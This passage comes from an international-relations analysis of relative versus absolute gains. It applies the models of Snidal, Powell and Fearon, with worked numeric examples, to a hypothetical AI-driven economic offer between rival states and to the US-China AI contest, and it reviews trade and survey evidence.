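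However, the same industrial capacity can produce offensive weapons. Drexler accepts this in *Coercive Cooperation*, where great powers choose between seeking defensive stability and offensive superiority. He thinks deep uncertainty about the outcome of an arms race should push them towards defence. That hope is reasonable, but A's safety would still depend partly on B's choice, so a cautious government in A would want the defences in place before B received its 700.

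Even if defence can work, a larger total helps A only if the cost of defence does not rise with B's wealth. Suppose A could make itself safe for a fixed 100 units. It can't afford this with 50 but can with 300, so growth solves the problem and B's 700 hardly matters. Now suppose A must spend one unit for every two that B spends on attack. If both spend the same fraction of their wealth on arms, A has three units for every seven of B's, which is too few whether the total is 1,000 or 100,000. If one unit of defence could hold off three of attack, A would be safe at either total. In the last two cases, A's safety depends on how much attack a unit of defence can hold off, and the size of the total has no effect.

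## Count the states whose position matters

In every calculation so far, A has compared itself only with B. A real government has other states to worry about, and when it turns down a deal to hold one rival back, it also gives up the chance to gain on the rest. Duncan Snidal built his reply to Grieco, *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), around this problem. He granted that winning sometimes matters more to states than doing well, but concluded that, while this is a real obstacle to cooperation between two states, it is much smaller if their situation was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with, and smaller again with more than two competitors.

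### Two states

海老名 (2022), in *相対的利得と国際交渉のダイナミクス*, restates Snidal's two-state model. (The author is Ichiro Ebina, and the title means "Relative gains and the dynamics of international negotiation".) Each state cooperates or defects, and the absolute payoffs are

A = ((0, F), (U, M)) and B = ((0, U), (F, M))

where A lists the first state's payoffs and B the second's. A state gets 0 if neither cooperates, M if both do, F if it defects while the other cooperates, and U if it cooperates alone. If the first state also minds what its partner gains, it acts on

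A − *r*B

with *r* above zero. The term covers both envy and the fear that a partner's gains will become a threat.

This expression equals (1 − *r*)A + *r*(A − B), which is Lieshout's version of Grieco's formula with *r* as the weight on the gap. A's refusal threshold becomes *r* = 0.38 (250/650). At *r* = 1, a state cares only about position.

To see what *r* does, take a *trust dilemma*, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does and to defect if the other defects. Let M be 4, F be 1 and U be −1. (The payoffs here and in the rest of the section are illustrations.)

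| What happens | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| This state defects alone | 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| This state cooperates alone | −1 | −1.5 | −1.8 | −2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At *r* = 0.5, a state that expects its partner to cooperate still does better by cooperating. At 0.8, it does better by defecting whatever its partner does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 1, whatever one state gains the other loses, so neither prefers joint cooperation to joint defection and they have nothing to negotiate about.

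In this case the change comes at *r* = 0.6, but other games have different thresholds. In *harmony*, each state does best by cooperating whatever the other does. In *chicken*, each state wants to defect if the other cooperates but would rather cooperate than have both defect.

| Game without relative concern | M | F | U | Becomes a prisoner's dilemma when *r* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
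| Trust dilemma | 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.60 |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 5 | −5 | already one |

The last row is the earlier prisoners' game with five added to every payoff. In that game, caring about position only increases the temptation to cheat.

According to 海老名, Snidal showed that the standard games turn into a prisoner's dilemma only when *r* is high. The threshold depends on the payoffs. In the trust dilemma, it would fall from 0.6 to 0.2 if a lone defector got 3 instead of 1. The result is therefore most reassuring where a state does far better under joint cooperation than it could by defecting. An exchange of AI-designed medicines might meet that condition, but a promise to hold back military AI probably would not, because a state that broke the promise alone could gain a great deal.

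Strong relative concern can also slow an agreement without blocking it. Ebina simulated two governments that bargain repeatedly, starting each round from the result of the last. Governments that cared only about absolute gains covered about 74% of the distance to the best compromise in the first round. Governments with the equivalent of *r* = 0.9 needed about ten rounds to get that far and fifty to come close to the compromise. At *r* = 1 they never moved. Ebina takes this as support for the institutionalists, but notes that governments that need many rounds gain little from each one, and so have little reason to keep talking. The simulation also leaves out the possibility that one side uses its early gains against the other, so a rival that fears this would not find the prospect of an eventual compromise very reassuring.

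### What outsiders change

Now suppose there is a third state, C, and all three states care only about position. Each judges its position as its own gain minus the average gain of the other two. Any two of them can sign a trade agreement that gives each signatory 10.

| Agreements in force | A's position | B's position | C's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A with B | +5 | +5 | −10 |
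| A with B, A with C | +10 | −5 | −5 |
| All three pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If A and B were alone, an agreement would leave them level, so neither would have a reason to sign. With C present, both move ahead of C by signing. C can then close half the gap by signing with A, and B and C can catch up with A by signing with each other. All three end up in the same relative position as at the start, but each is 20 units richer, and a state that cancelled an agreement would fall behind. So states with no interest in wealth can end up trading with everyone.

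This illustration gives both parties to an agreement the same gain, but Grieco worried about deals that favour one side. In a 1993 exchange with colleagues, Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions let Snidal avoid the realist arguments. Snidal responded with a further proof that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. That proof does not depend on the assumptions Grieco disliked.

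The offer to A is a useful check because the gains are far from equal. Suppose A cares only about position, worries equally about every other state, and expects all of them except B to gain nothing. With *n* states in total, A's score is 250 − 650/(*n* − 1).

| Number of states | Average gain of the others | A's score | A's answer | Smallest fraction of the gain A would take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
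| 2 | 650 | −400 | Refuse | 1/2 |
| 3 | 325 | −75 | Refuse | 1/3 |
| 4 | 217 | +33 | Accept | 1/4 |
| 6 | 130 | +120 | Accept | 1/6 |
| 11 | 65 | +185 | Accept | 1/11 |

With three states, A still refuses, and with four it accepts the same 300. The last column is based on the rule that with *n* states, A wants at least 1/*n* of the total gain, because a smaller share would put it below the average. Its 250 is 27.8% of the 900, which is between a quarter and a third.

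These results are for the most extreme type of state, which gives no weight to its own wealth. If A weighted its own gain and its position equally (*r* = 0.5), it would refuse the offer when alone with B, with a score of −75. Adding a single outsider would raise the score to about +88, and A would accept. Snidal's argument therefore holds even for a lopsided split, at least when A regards all the other states alike.

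It also depends on the outsiders staying poor. This fails for a *public good*, something that benefits everyone whether or not they helped provide it. Suppose A and B each put 4 units into a vaccine worth 10 to every state. They gain 6 each, while C contributes nothing and gains 10, so both fall behind C. *The absolute-relative-gains debate and the possibility of cooperation in varying situations*, a project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, claims that Snidal's conclusions are wrong for public goods among many states. The claim rests on the researcher's own master's dissertation, which is weak support, but the arithmetic shows that the problem is real. If B's AI produced cheap energy for its partners and open drug designs for everyone, A would have fewer states to pull ahead of.

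Mosher (2003) raised a further objection in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System*. He argued that states compare percentage gains, and that the number of states now usually grows because an existing state breaks up. He found that, under these assumptions, concern about relative gains can keep blocking cooperation in many conditions as the number of states rises.

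In the example, suppose B splits into two states, each with 25 units and an expected gain of 325. In absolute terms, A's score improves from −400 to −75. In percentage terms, A gains 500% and each new state gains 1,300%, just as B would have, so A still objects. But adding two outsiders with 50 units each and no gain would still bring the average for the others down to 433%, and A would accept. A is more willing to accept when the deal leaves other states behind, and simply counting states can miss this.

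### Give the rival its proper weight

The assumption that A worries equally about every other state is the hardest to defend. Few governments fear a distant island republic as much as a hostile great power, and The Open University's *China and the USA* notes that many realists also expect this difference.

Let *q* be the fraction of A's concern that falls on B. If only A and B gain from the deal, A's score is 250 − 650*q*, so A refuses once *q* exceeds 250/650, or 38%. The threshold for *r* is the same, because a state that cares only about position but spreads its concern over many others behaves towards B like a state with mixed motives.

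With four states and equal weights, A puts a third of its concern on B and accepts. If A instead puts half its concern on B and a quarter on each of the others, its score drops to −75. Adding forty more small states would make no difference if A still put half its concern on B. The number of countries is useful only as a first guess at *q*, and it is a poor guess when A has only one serious rival.

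Snidal allowed that relative gains might still shape who cooperates with whom when a small number of states are the most central actors. In a *bipolar* system, one that two great powers dominate, each power is concerned mostly with the other, so the calculation comes close to the two-state case. His conclusion that relative gains "cannot prop up the realist critique" still holds for cooperation among states in general, but the case of interest here may be an exception.

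Alliances also change the weights. Suppose B passes 200 of its 650 to C. If A puts a weight of one half on B and a quarter on C, its score improves from −75 to −25, and it would accept if B gave away 300. But if A expects C to fight on B's side, it will weigh C's wealth as heavily as B's, and the transfer will not improve A's score. B can reassure A by enriching states that A does not fear, but if B enriches its own allies, A may just worry about them instead.

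Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, expected such worries to fade after the Cold War. He argued that with several great powers and shifting alliances, a state is unlikely to make itself safer by cutting economic cooperation. He added that the state must also consider how much economic conflict would worsen the threats it faces, a drawback of refusal that A's score omits. His forecast depended partly on trade between the most threatening pairs of countries involving little relative gain, so it doesn't cover an offer that puts B 400 units ahead.

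More players can also make war harder to avoid. In the standard bargaining model of war, fighting destroys lives and resources, so if both sides know the odds and can keep their promises, some agreement always exists that both prefer to fighting. Gallop (2016) showed in *More dangerous than dyads* that this guarantee holds only with two parties, and that war can be an equilibrium with three.

A simple example, which is not his model, gives some idea of why. Two equal states are dividing 100 units, and a war would destroy 10. Each expects 45 from fighting, so any division that gives both at least 45 is safe. If three states divide the 100 instead, and any two can defeat the third and share the remaining 90, the two poorest always gain by attacking the richest, because a peaceful division never gives them more than 67 between them. A third state may make A more willing to sign with B but also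 make their agreement less secure.

### How many states count in the AI contest

Competition at the frontier of AI looks close to bipolar. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, an assessment of the contest in 2026, treats the United States and China as the two main competitors, with strengths in different areas. American export controls keep China's total AI computing power substantially below what American firms can use. Chinese developers have repeatedly called this a core limit on their ability to compete at the frontier. They get around it partly by smuggling chips, renting computing power abroad and training their models on the output of American ones, but the United States could restrict these routes further.

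China leads in other things that AI needs. It dominates the supply of critical raw materials, magnets and batteries, and Rhodium thinks it could use this to stall American and allied production of robots and other devices. Its developers also offer cheap, near-frontier models that are *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. Rhodium considers China the only country with a credible path to high self-sufficiency across the whole range of technologies, from minerals to applications.

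The American position depends on other countries because the most advanced American chips rely on foreign manufacturers and on single suppliers of equipment and materials in Asia and Europe. Rhodium therefore measures China against a "G7+" group of the United States, Canada, Britain, Japan, the whole European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel. The group has 37 jurisdictions, counting each EU member separately. On a simple count of states, a contest involving that many would fall well within the range where Snidal finds that concern about relative gains does little to prevent cooperation.

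Whether it belongs there depends on how the 37 behave. If they pool their markets and production, as Rhodium recommends, China faces something close to a single opponent and has reason to count their gains along with America's. A coalition that strengthens the American side could therefore make China less willing to accept a share. If the 37 instead bargain separately with Washington and Beijing, they are more like the outsiders in the three-state example, and each great power has to worry that the other will sign with them first.

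There is some evidence for the looser arrangement. The discovery of a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model led to export controls, and Anthropic abruptly shut the model off for all users. Middle powers protested. Rhodium reports a growing view among them that relying on closed American models threatens their sovereignty, since someone else can cut off their access. Open-weight models, including Chinese ones, give them an alternative. But Rhodium expects middle powers to struggle to build credible independent systems, so their leverage comes mostly from choosing between suppliers. Many have strong security reasons to choose the American side.

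A middle power's calculation may look unlike China's. Suppose one is offered a deal worth 50 to itself and 400 to the United States, and 10% of its concern is about the United States and 50% about a hostile neighbour. If the neighbour gets nothing, the deal scores +10 even for a state that cares only about position. If the neighbour already has an arrangement with China worth 100, signing scores −40 and refusing −50, so the middle power still signs. Its rivalry with the neighbour makes it more willing to deal with a great power it has little reason to fear.

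China surely puts a much higher weight on the United States, as the United States would on China if the lead changed hands, though the weight may differ between goods. In the mixed package considered earlier, A gained 200 in consumer goods and 50 in computing power, while B gained 350 and 300. A would object to the split of consumer goods only if B accounted for more than 57% of its concern. For computing power, the limit is 17%. Each great power very likely puts at least 17% of its concern about computing power on the other, so a negotiator should treat that part of an offer as a two-state problem, however many countries sign the agreement.

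## Ask what a lead could be used for

Grieco's *k* measures how much a government minds a rival's gain, but doesn't explain why it minds. Powell (1991) offered an explanation in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*. The states in his model want only absolute gains, but they still turn down some deals that favour a rival, because the rival could use its lead to take things from them later. If he is right, an analyst can spend less time guessing how A feels about B's 700 and more time working out what B could do with it.

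### Powell's model

Two states interact over two periods. In the first, each decides whether to cooperate, for example by opening its markets. Cooperation makes both richer, but one may gain more. In the second, either state can attack, and the one that gained more in the first period is more likely to win. Even the winner loses something by fighting. Each state wants the largest total for itself over both periods and doesn't care how much the other gets.

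We can predict what such states will do by starting with the second period. If one state is ahead when that period begins but would lose more in a war than it could win, it leaves its partner alone. Both states can foresee this, so in the first period they ignore the gap and cooperate. But if the leader's losses from fighting would be small enough for it to gain from an attack, the other state foresees that too, and it refuses to cooperate because it would soon lose what it gained.

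The states therefore behave as the institutionalists described when using force would bring them heavy losses, and as Grieco described when the losses would be small. Their goals are the same in both cases. Powell concluded that many of the differences between the two theories were special cases of his model. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* compares this with the way economists treat firms. Economists assume that a firm wants to maximise profit whether it is a monopolist or has many competitors, although it behaves differently in each situation.

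### When an attack would pay

Numbers help to show how cheap force has to be. (The calculations for A and B are illustrations, and the set-up is not Powell's own.) Suppose A accepts the offer, so that it holds 300 and B holds 700, and that the winner of a war would take all 1,000. B's chance of winning is

700^*m* / (700^*m* + 300^*m*)

where *m* is *decisiveness*, or how strongly a lead in resources raises the chance of winning a conflict. At *m* = 0, resources make no difference and each side has an even chance. At *m* = 1, B's chance equals its share of the resources, 70%. A 70% chance of 1,000 is worth 700, which B already has, so an attack can't pay however little it costs.

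| *m* | B's chance of winning | B's expected gain from attacking, before its war costs | A's expected holding if B attacks, before its war costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | −96 | 396 |
| 1 | 70% | 0 | 300 |
| 2 | 84% | 145 | 155 |
| 3 | 93% | 227 | 73 |
| 4 | 97% | 267 | 33 |

At *m* = 3, B gains by attacking whenever the war would cost it less than 227. A can then expect to keep 73, minus its own war costs. If A refuses the offer, both states stay at 50 and are equally strong. Neither has a reason to attack, because an even chance of 100 is worth only the 50 it already holds. So if A expects B to attack, it should refuse the offer when the war would cost it more than 23, because it would end up with less than 50 even though the offer multiplies its wealth by six.

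Now suppose a war would cost each side 100. At *m* = 3, B attacks and A's expected result is −27, so A refuses. If the cost to each side rises to 250, B no longer gains by attacking, and A can safely take the 300. An analyst who knew only A's answers would infer a *k* above 0.625 in the first case and below it in the second, although A's preferences had not changed. Only the higher cost to B reassures A. Raising A's war costs alone would make A more reluctant to sign.

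Whether B would profit from attacking also depends on the split. With a war cost of 100 and *m* = 3, B would still profit if it held 600 and A held 400, but not if it held 550 and A held 450. A state that wanted only to keep its share would therefore insist on nearly half, as Grieco's formula predicts for a state with a *k* of about 4.

Expected value is probably too weak a test. At *m* = 2 and a war cost of 100 each, B would attack, but A could still expect 55, slightly more than the 50 it gets by refusing. Few governments would sign if the most likely result was the end of their state.

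This reasoning also implies that two states whose nuclear forces could survive a surprise attack should worry less about gaps, since either would lose more in a full-scale war than it could gain. How far AI could change that, or raise *m*, needs a separate estimate.

### B may not need to fight

B would presumably rather collect without a war. Powell returned to this kind of bargaining in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), where he considers a state that faces a dissatisfied adversary and knows exactly what the adversary could gain by fighting. If fighting is costly and the bargain happens only once, the state always does better to buy the adversary off, however large the concession. It has to offer only what the adversary could expect from a war, and it keeps whatever the war would have consumed.

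With *m* at 3 and a war cost of 100 for each side, B expects 827 from a war. A can satisfy B by handing over 127 units and keeping 173. A would expect −27 from fighting, so the deal leaves it 200 better off, which equals the two sides' combined war costs.

But the concession also makes B stronger. With 827 units against 173, B's chance of winning rises to 99%, and a war is now worth 891 to it, so A has to give up another 64. If A keeps making the smallest concession that will satisfy B for the moment, it ends up with about 101. That is still twice its original 50, so A could sensibly accept the offer even though it expected to lose most of its share. If B would lose only 20 units in the fighting, A would end up with about 20 and should refuse. Accepting leaves A better off only if B's losses in the fighting would exceed about 50.

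All this assumes that A chooses the size of each concession. If B makes the demands, it can ask for more, and A could end up with nothing, because fighting a war would leave A worse off than surrendering.

The political scientist James Fearon studied this process in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, in which two states divide territory repeatedly and each division sets their odds of winning a war in the next round. Powell's examples of such territory are Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the Six-Day War of 1967. According to Powell, Fearon found that the threatened state gives way piece by piece and never fights early, provided that small concessions change the odds only slightly. The side making the demands always asks for just enough to leave the other indifferent between fighting and giving in.

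If A is indifferent between fighting and keeping the peace at every step, its prospects are no better than if it had fought at the start. A long peace would therefore not prove that A was foolish to worry about B's lead.

Fearon's result fails if one concession abruptly changes the odds of winning a war, as the loss of a mountain pass or a river crossing might. In his model, a jump of any size can lead to war if the states are patient enough. Powell thought this depended on an unrealistic feature of the model, that the losses from fighting become negligible compared with a long stream of benefits. If war instead destroys a tenth of everything at stake, the odds have to jump by at least 11 percentage points before fighting is certain. An analyst reading an AI offer should look for any single item that could shift the odds that much. Cash is unlikely to, but a large block of computing power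 could.

### Gains that cumulate

B's lead can also grow without any concession from A. The political scientist John Matthews argued in 1996 that states have most reason to worry about relative gains when an advantage in one round makes a further advantage in the next more likely.

Suppose B's 700 grows by 10% a year because B can reinvest it in better AI, while A's 300 grows by 5%. After ten years, B has 3.7 times as much as A, up from 2.3. At *m* = 2, B's chance of winning a war has risen from 84% to 93%, the same chance it had at the start with *m* = 3, so a government that planned only for the first year would badly underestimate the danger.

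The gap can also close if A's economy grows faster than B's, perhaps because A can copy what B had to invent. A can then accept a poor split at the start. For each part of an offer, the analyst needs to know whether having more of it now helps a state get more of it later. Food and medicine mostly don't have this effect, although healthier workers produce somewhat more. Computing power may, if a state can use it to design better chips and AI.

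### Why B cannot promise restraint

In the example, B stays at 50 unless A consents, so B would promise never to attack. But once B holds 700, nobody can make it keep the promise. This is a *commitment problem*, in which both sides would prefer an agreement to what they end up with, but at least one can't bind itself to honour it.

Powell's 2006 article traces several causes of war to this problem. In his model, two states divide a stream of benefits over time and can't commit themselves to future divisions. Either can use force to secure a share of the stream, but fighting destroys part of it. If power shifts far and fast enough, the declining state attacks while it still has a good chance of winning.

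The rising state can't simply pay the declining state not to fight. Suppose that 1,000 units are available every year, and that A and B are equally strong this year, but from next year B will have a 93% chance of winning a war. A war would destroy a tenth of each year's output and give the winner the rest. If A fights now, it has an even chance of getting 900 a year, so it can expect an average of 450. B can try to prevent this by giving A the whole 1,000 this year. But from next year B could expect 837 a year from fighting, so A can count on at most 163 a year. By the end of the third year, A would have received at most 1,326 from peace and could have expected 1,350 from war, and the difference keeps growing.

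Both states would be better off if B gave A 500 every year and kept 500, since each can expect only 450 a year from a war now. But A knows that next year B would be strong enough to demand 834.

Powell's general result is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than the *bargaining surplus*, the difference between everything there is to divide and what the two sides could secure for themselves by force. For very patient states, this comes to

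Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction that war destroys. In the example, Δ is 0.43 and *d* is 0.1, so the left side is 0.38 and A fights. A war would have to destroy about 30% of output to remove the temptation. Slowing the shift would also work. If B's chance rose to 93% in four equal yearly steps, Δ would be just under 0.11 each year and the left side just under 0.10, so B could buy A off one year at a time.

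Refusing an offer is a milder response to the same fear. It avoids a war but leaves A with only 50, so it makes sense only if A expects to keep less than 50 from the deal. A government that expected to keep 166 should sign if its only alternative was to refuse, though it might be even more tempted to fight for the whole amount while the odds were even. If B could grow without A's consent, refusal would achieve little, and A would have to choose between accepting B's rise and trying to stop it by force. Sjöström (2024) calls the second choice the "Thucydides trap", in which a state that wants only security attacks because its opponent is becoming too powerful.

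Patience works against cooperation here, whereas in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, caring about the next round gave players a reason to keep cooperating. If A cared only about this year, it would take B's 1,000 and keep the peace. The more A cares about later years, the more the 166 matters. So a negotiator can't assume that a far-sighted government will be easier to deal with.

A similar problem arises when striking first gives an advantage. A state that negotiates gives its opponent the chance to attack first, and Powell treats this as another sudden shift in power. Suppose striking first raises a state's chance of winning by *f*, being struck first lowers it by *f*, and war destroys a fraction *d* of what is at stake. Patient states then have no division that both prefer to attacking if 2*f*(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. If war destroys a tenth of what is at stake, an *f* of 6 percentage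 points is enough to rule out such a division.

None of this depends on either side misjudging the other. Powell's main historical example is Britain in the 1930s, which made growing concessions to Germany while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain was less uncertain and more willing to fight. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way to accommodate Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East. Inspections could likewise show A exactly what B has built, but A might refuse because of what it learned. Even a reassuring inspection report would cover only B's present forces.

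Powell describes another way states can end up fighting even when they know the odds. Deterrence may work but cost so much each year that a war to remove the threat looks cheaper. President Eisenhower appears to have considered this in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of keeping ahead indefinitely could "drive us to war" or into a form of dictatorship.

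This is partly good news for A. With 300 units, it could spend up to 250 on deterring B and still have 50 left for everything else, which is as much as it has now in total. A should therefore accept if it can deter B for less than 250 and can get its defences ready before B is strong enough to attack. But A would have to spend on deterrence every year, and would probably have to spend more each year if B's lead is growing.

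### Whether the refusal is a tragedy

Realists often call international politics tragic, because states that want only to be safe end up in arms races and wars that leave them all worse off. Fearon objected in his 2018 paper that politics can't be both tragic in this sense and wholly zero-sum. In a zero-sum contest, one side gains whatever the other loses, so no outcome is worse for both sides than another.

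The objection is correct, and it separates two explanations of A's refusal that look the same to an observer. If both states cared only about the gap, the deal would be worth −400 to A and +400 to B, and refusal would be worth zero to each. A would be right to refuse and would lose nothing it cared about. In Powell's account, the refusal wastes 900 units that both states wanted. Both would prefer the 300/700 split if someone could guarantee that B would never use its lead against A.

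An analyst can therefore ask whether a state would sign if its safety were certain. If it would, it is not playing a zero-sum game, however often its officials talk about the balance of power. Changes to the military situation might persuade it to sign, but they would not persuade a state that minded the gap itself.

### Pressure short of war

Grieco complained in 1993 that Powell's model leaves out other reasons for caring about relative gains. The complaint has some merit, because his own case rested largely on trade talks among rich allies who were not planning to attack one another. If those governments turned down agreements because their partners would gain more, fear of invasion is a poor explanation. The possibility that an ally may become an enemy in thirty years is also a weak explanation, because a danger that remote could be used to explain almost any refusal.

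A state could more plausibly use a lead to exploit its rival's dependence. Suppose A accepts the 300 and comes to rely on energy from B. If B cut off the supply, A would lose 200 a year and B would lose 20. B could demand concessions worth almost 200, and A would still be better off giving in than losing the supply. B wouldn't need to threaten force, so raising the cost of war would not protect A.

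Even so, A would be left with at least 100, twice what it has if it refuses. For a state that cares only about wealth, the threat of a cut-off is a reason to refuse the whole offer only if a cut-off could leave it worse off than no deal. That could happen if A had let its own power stations and farms close because B's goods were so cheap. A cut-off might then cost it 270 and leave it with 30. But a state that keeps its old capacity working can always go back to roughly 50, whereas a military defeat could leave it with nothing. For gains this large, I expect force to be the stronger reason to refuse, unless B demanded things A values more than wealth, such as military bases or a say in who governs.

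Leverage also depends on how much each state would lose without a deal. Wikisum's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and international cooperation*, from an archive of graduate students' notes, summarises Fearon's argument that a state which loses less without an agreement will hold out longer for better terms. The states don't know in advance which of them that is, so they may have to find out by holding out. A and B could therefore go through an actual cut-off that harmed both before either gave way.

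The length of the agreement affects this contest. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon argued that states that expect to deal with each other far into the future can enforce an agreement more easily but may take longer to settle its terms, because each has more to gain from a better bargain. If B offers A a share for fifty years, both have good reason to argue over every unit. They may agree sooner on a one-year share, but B can then threaten to withhold it at every renewal.

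## Compare the estimate with how states and publics have behaved

If states turn down unequal deals because they fear what a partner could do with its lead, they should object most when the partner is dangerous or when the goods can soon strengthen its army. They should also object more when they have few other rivals. Trade policy and survey experiments offer some evidence on these predictions, though none of it measures *k* directly and much of it has more than one plausible explanation.

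### Allies quarrelling over trade rules

In *Cooperation among Nations* (1990), Grieco tested his theory on the codes that governments had negotiated in the Tokyo Round. The codes dealt with *non-tariff barriers*, which are measures other than customs duties that keep out foreign goods. A World Bank summary of the round lists agreements on technical standards, the valuation of goods at customs, subsidies, and dumping (selling goods abroad at unfairly low prices). Grieco followed the codes from 1980 to 1987, looking at whether governments kept the rules, how they settled disputes, and how they wrote further rules.

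The United States and the European Community cooperated much better under some codes than under others. Institutionalists would expect them to cooperate well, since they were allies with little reason to fear attack from each other and the codes gave both sides procedures for handling complaints. Past enmity can't explain the difference, because the partners were the same each time. Grieco attributed it to the Europeans' fear that the Americans would gain more from some of the codes.

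The evidence fits Grieco's theory, but a government may also resist a code because it expects its own industries to suffer. Liberman complained that earlier studies of relative gains had failed to separate policies that protect a state's security from those that protect its prosperity, and had exaggerated their findings as a result. In an invented example, a code would bring the Community 5 units in its first years and the United States 20. If the Community refuses, an observer using Grieco's formula would infer a *k* above 0.33. But if American competition would also stop a young European industry from earning 8 units later, the code would leave the Community 3 units worse off, and the Community would refuse even at *k* = 0.

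Michael Mastanduno's 1991 study of America's response to Japanese industrial policy (government support for chosen industries) raises the same difficulty. Yeung and Quek, in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* (2022), quote his conclusion that the American shift towards protectionism in the late 1980s showed "clear signs of relative gains-seeking behavior" in the policy process. It is easier to show that officials thought in these terms than that the United States gave up a gain of its own to hold Japan back. Japan depended on American military protection, so fear of a Japanese attack is not a credible motive. Fear of depending on Japanese suppliers would count as a concern about relative position, but a wish to keep profitable industries at home would not.

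The timing fits Grieco's account of what raises *k* in two ways. The Soviet threat was fading by the late 1980s, which gave the allies less reason to welcome each other's strength. Japan was also catching up, and Grieco expected a state in relative decline to watch gaps more closely. We can't tell from a single case which of these mattered.

### Trade with likely and actual enemies

Trade with an adversary should be a better test, because the partner's gain is plainly dangerous. Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield argued in 1993 that trade has a *security externality*, a side effect on the states' safety, because a partner can spend its profits on arms. They therefore expected states to prefer trading with allies. Yeung and Quek report that Gowa and Mansfield found free trade to be more frequent within military alliances than across them. Gowa and Mansfield also found that alliances affected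 trade more strongly in bipolar periods than in multipolar ones, which supports the prediction that states are more sensitive to relative gains when they have few competitors.

Their evidence is about how much states traded, but Grieco's claim is about who gained more. Two allies may trade heavily because their economies suit each other or their laws are similar, and both could have a *k* of zero. A bloc might also trade little with its enemies because it has banned a few military goods and nothing else.

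Liberman studied two pairs of great powers that later went to war: Britain and Germany before the First World War, and the United States and Japan before the Second. He concluded that relative economic gains were not very important when there were several great powers. These should have been easy cases for a realist, so the result counts against a high *k* for trade in general. But both cases come from multipolar periods, so they can't show what the same governments would have done with a single rival.

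A realist could point to how the American case ended. After years of Japanese expansion in Asia, the United States restricted scrap metal exports to Japan in 1940 and cut off its oil in 1941. A navy at war needs both, so American concern seems to have risen with the threat and with the military usefulness of the goods. Japan attacked within months of the oil embargo, which supports Liberman's warning that economic conflict can worsen the danger it is supposed to reduce. A government in A's position would have to weigh that risk before refusing.

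*k* should be highest once a war has begun. *Sleeping with the Enemy* compared trade between seven pairs of states since 1870 before and after war broke out. In most cases, war had no significant effect on trade, and where trade fell, the decline was sometimes temporary. With only seven pairs and patchy records, a real drop could easily go undetected. Total trade can also hold steady even when states ban the most dangerous goods. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that states refuse any deal in which an enemy gains more.

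Continued trade is easier to reconcile with Grieco's formula, under which only the side that gains less has a reason to stop. If that side keeps trading, its *k* must be below some limit, and calculating that limit requires knowing how the two sides divided the gains.

*Trade in War* argues that states decide which goods to keep selling to an enemy based on how long the enemy would need to turn the gains from trade into military strength, and how much revenue they would lose by stopping.

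| | The enemy can use its gains in the current war | The enemy can't use them in time |
|---|---|---|
| **Stopping would cost a lot of revenue** | Trade continues | Trade continues |
| **Stopping would cost little** | Trade stops | Trade continues |

Revenue matters because it pays for the state's security after the war. If neutral merchants can sell the enemy the same goods, a ban also gives up income without denying the enemy much. In the formula, a large loss of revenue from a ban means the state's own gain from the trade, *V*, is large. A state can therefore sell an enemy something dangerous even though its *k* for that good is high.

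The other condition, time, is more useful for estimating *k*, but wartime evidence on it can mislead. Suppose a shipment of machine tools would take three years to increase the enemy's output of guns. A government that expects the war to end within a year can safely sell them. In a peacetime rivalry with no expected end, the same tools would have time to increase the rival's output. Wartime trade in slow-acting goods may therefore show that a government was thinking about the next few months. An analyst who applied the same low *k* to a rivalry that might last thirty years would probably underestimate the government's concern.

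### Citizens' views of unequal gains

Experiments can separate motives that occur together in the historical record. A researcher describes a deal to randomly chosen groups of people, changes one detail between groups and compares the answers. The difference shows the effect of that detail, at least on people reading about an imaginary policy.

In *Motivations for choice* (2002), Rousseau surveyed students at four American universities and, separately, members of the public in Virginia. According to Yeung and Quek, Rousseau asked whether they would support a trade agreement that brought small gains to the United States and major gains to Russia, China, Japan or Canada. Each person read about only one of the four countries. Support was higher for agreements with Russia or Canada than for those with China or Japan.

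A theory of threat would predict the result for Canada, but not the results for Japan and Russia. Japan was an ally that could not threaten the United States with invasion, whereas Russia had thousands of nuclear warheads. Perhaps people were thinking of commercial competition. The experiment can't show how much they minded the unequal split, because everyone read about the same split and only the partner country changed. Someone who disliked all trade with Japan would have given the same answer as someone who feared that Japan would pull ahead.

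Richard Herrmann, Philip Tetlock and Matthew Diascro (2001) wrote twelve scenarios that varied how much the United States gained relative to its partner, whether the partner was an ally or an enemy, and whether it was rich or poor. Support for trade restrictions was strongest when the United States fell behind a wealthy enemy. This fits the prediction about threat better than Rousseau's result does. According to Yeung and Quek, only a "sizable proportion" of respondents reasoned this way, so a single *k* would misrepresent the American public.

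Yeung and Quek isolated the effect of the gap. In August 2018, during the US-China trade war, they surveyed 1,733 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. Some respondents read that the United States proposed to remove limits on imports and that this would benefit both Americans and the citizens of the partner country, which was either China or an unnamed "Country X". Half of these respondents also read that the foreigners would gain significantly more.

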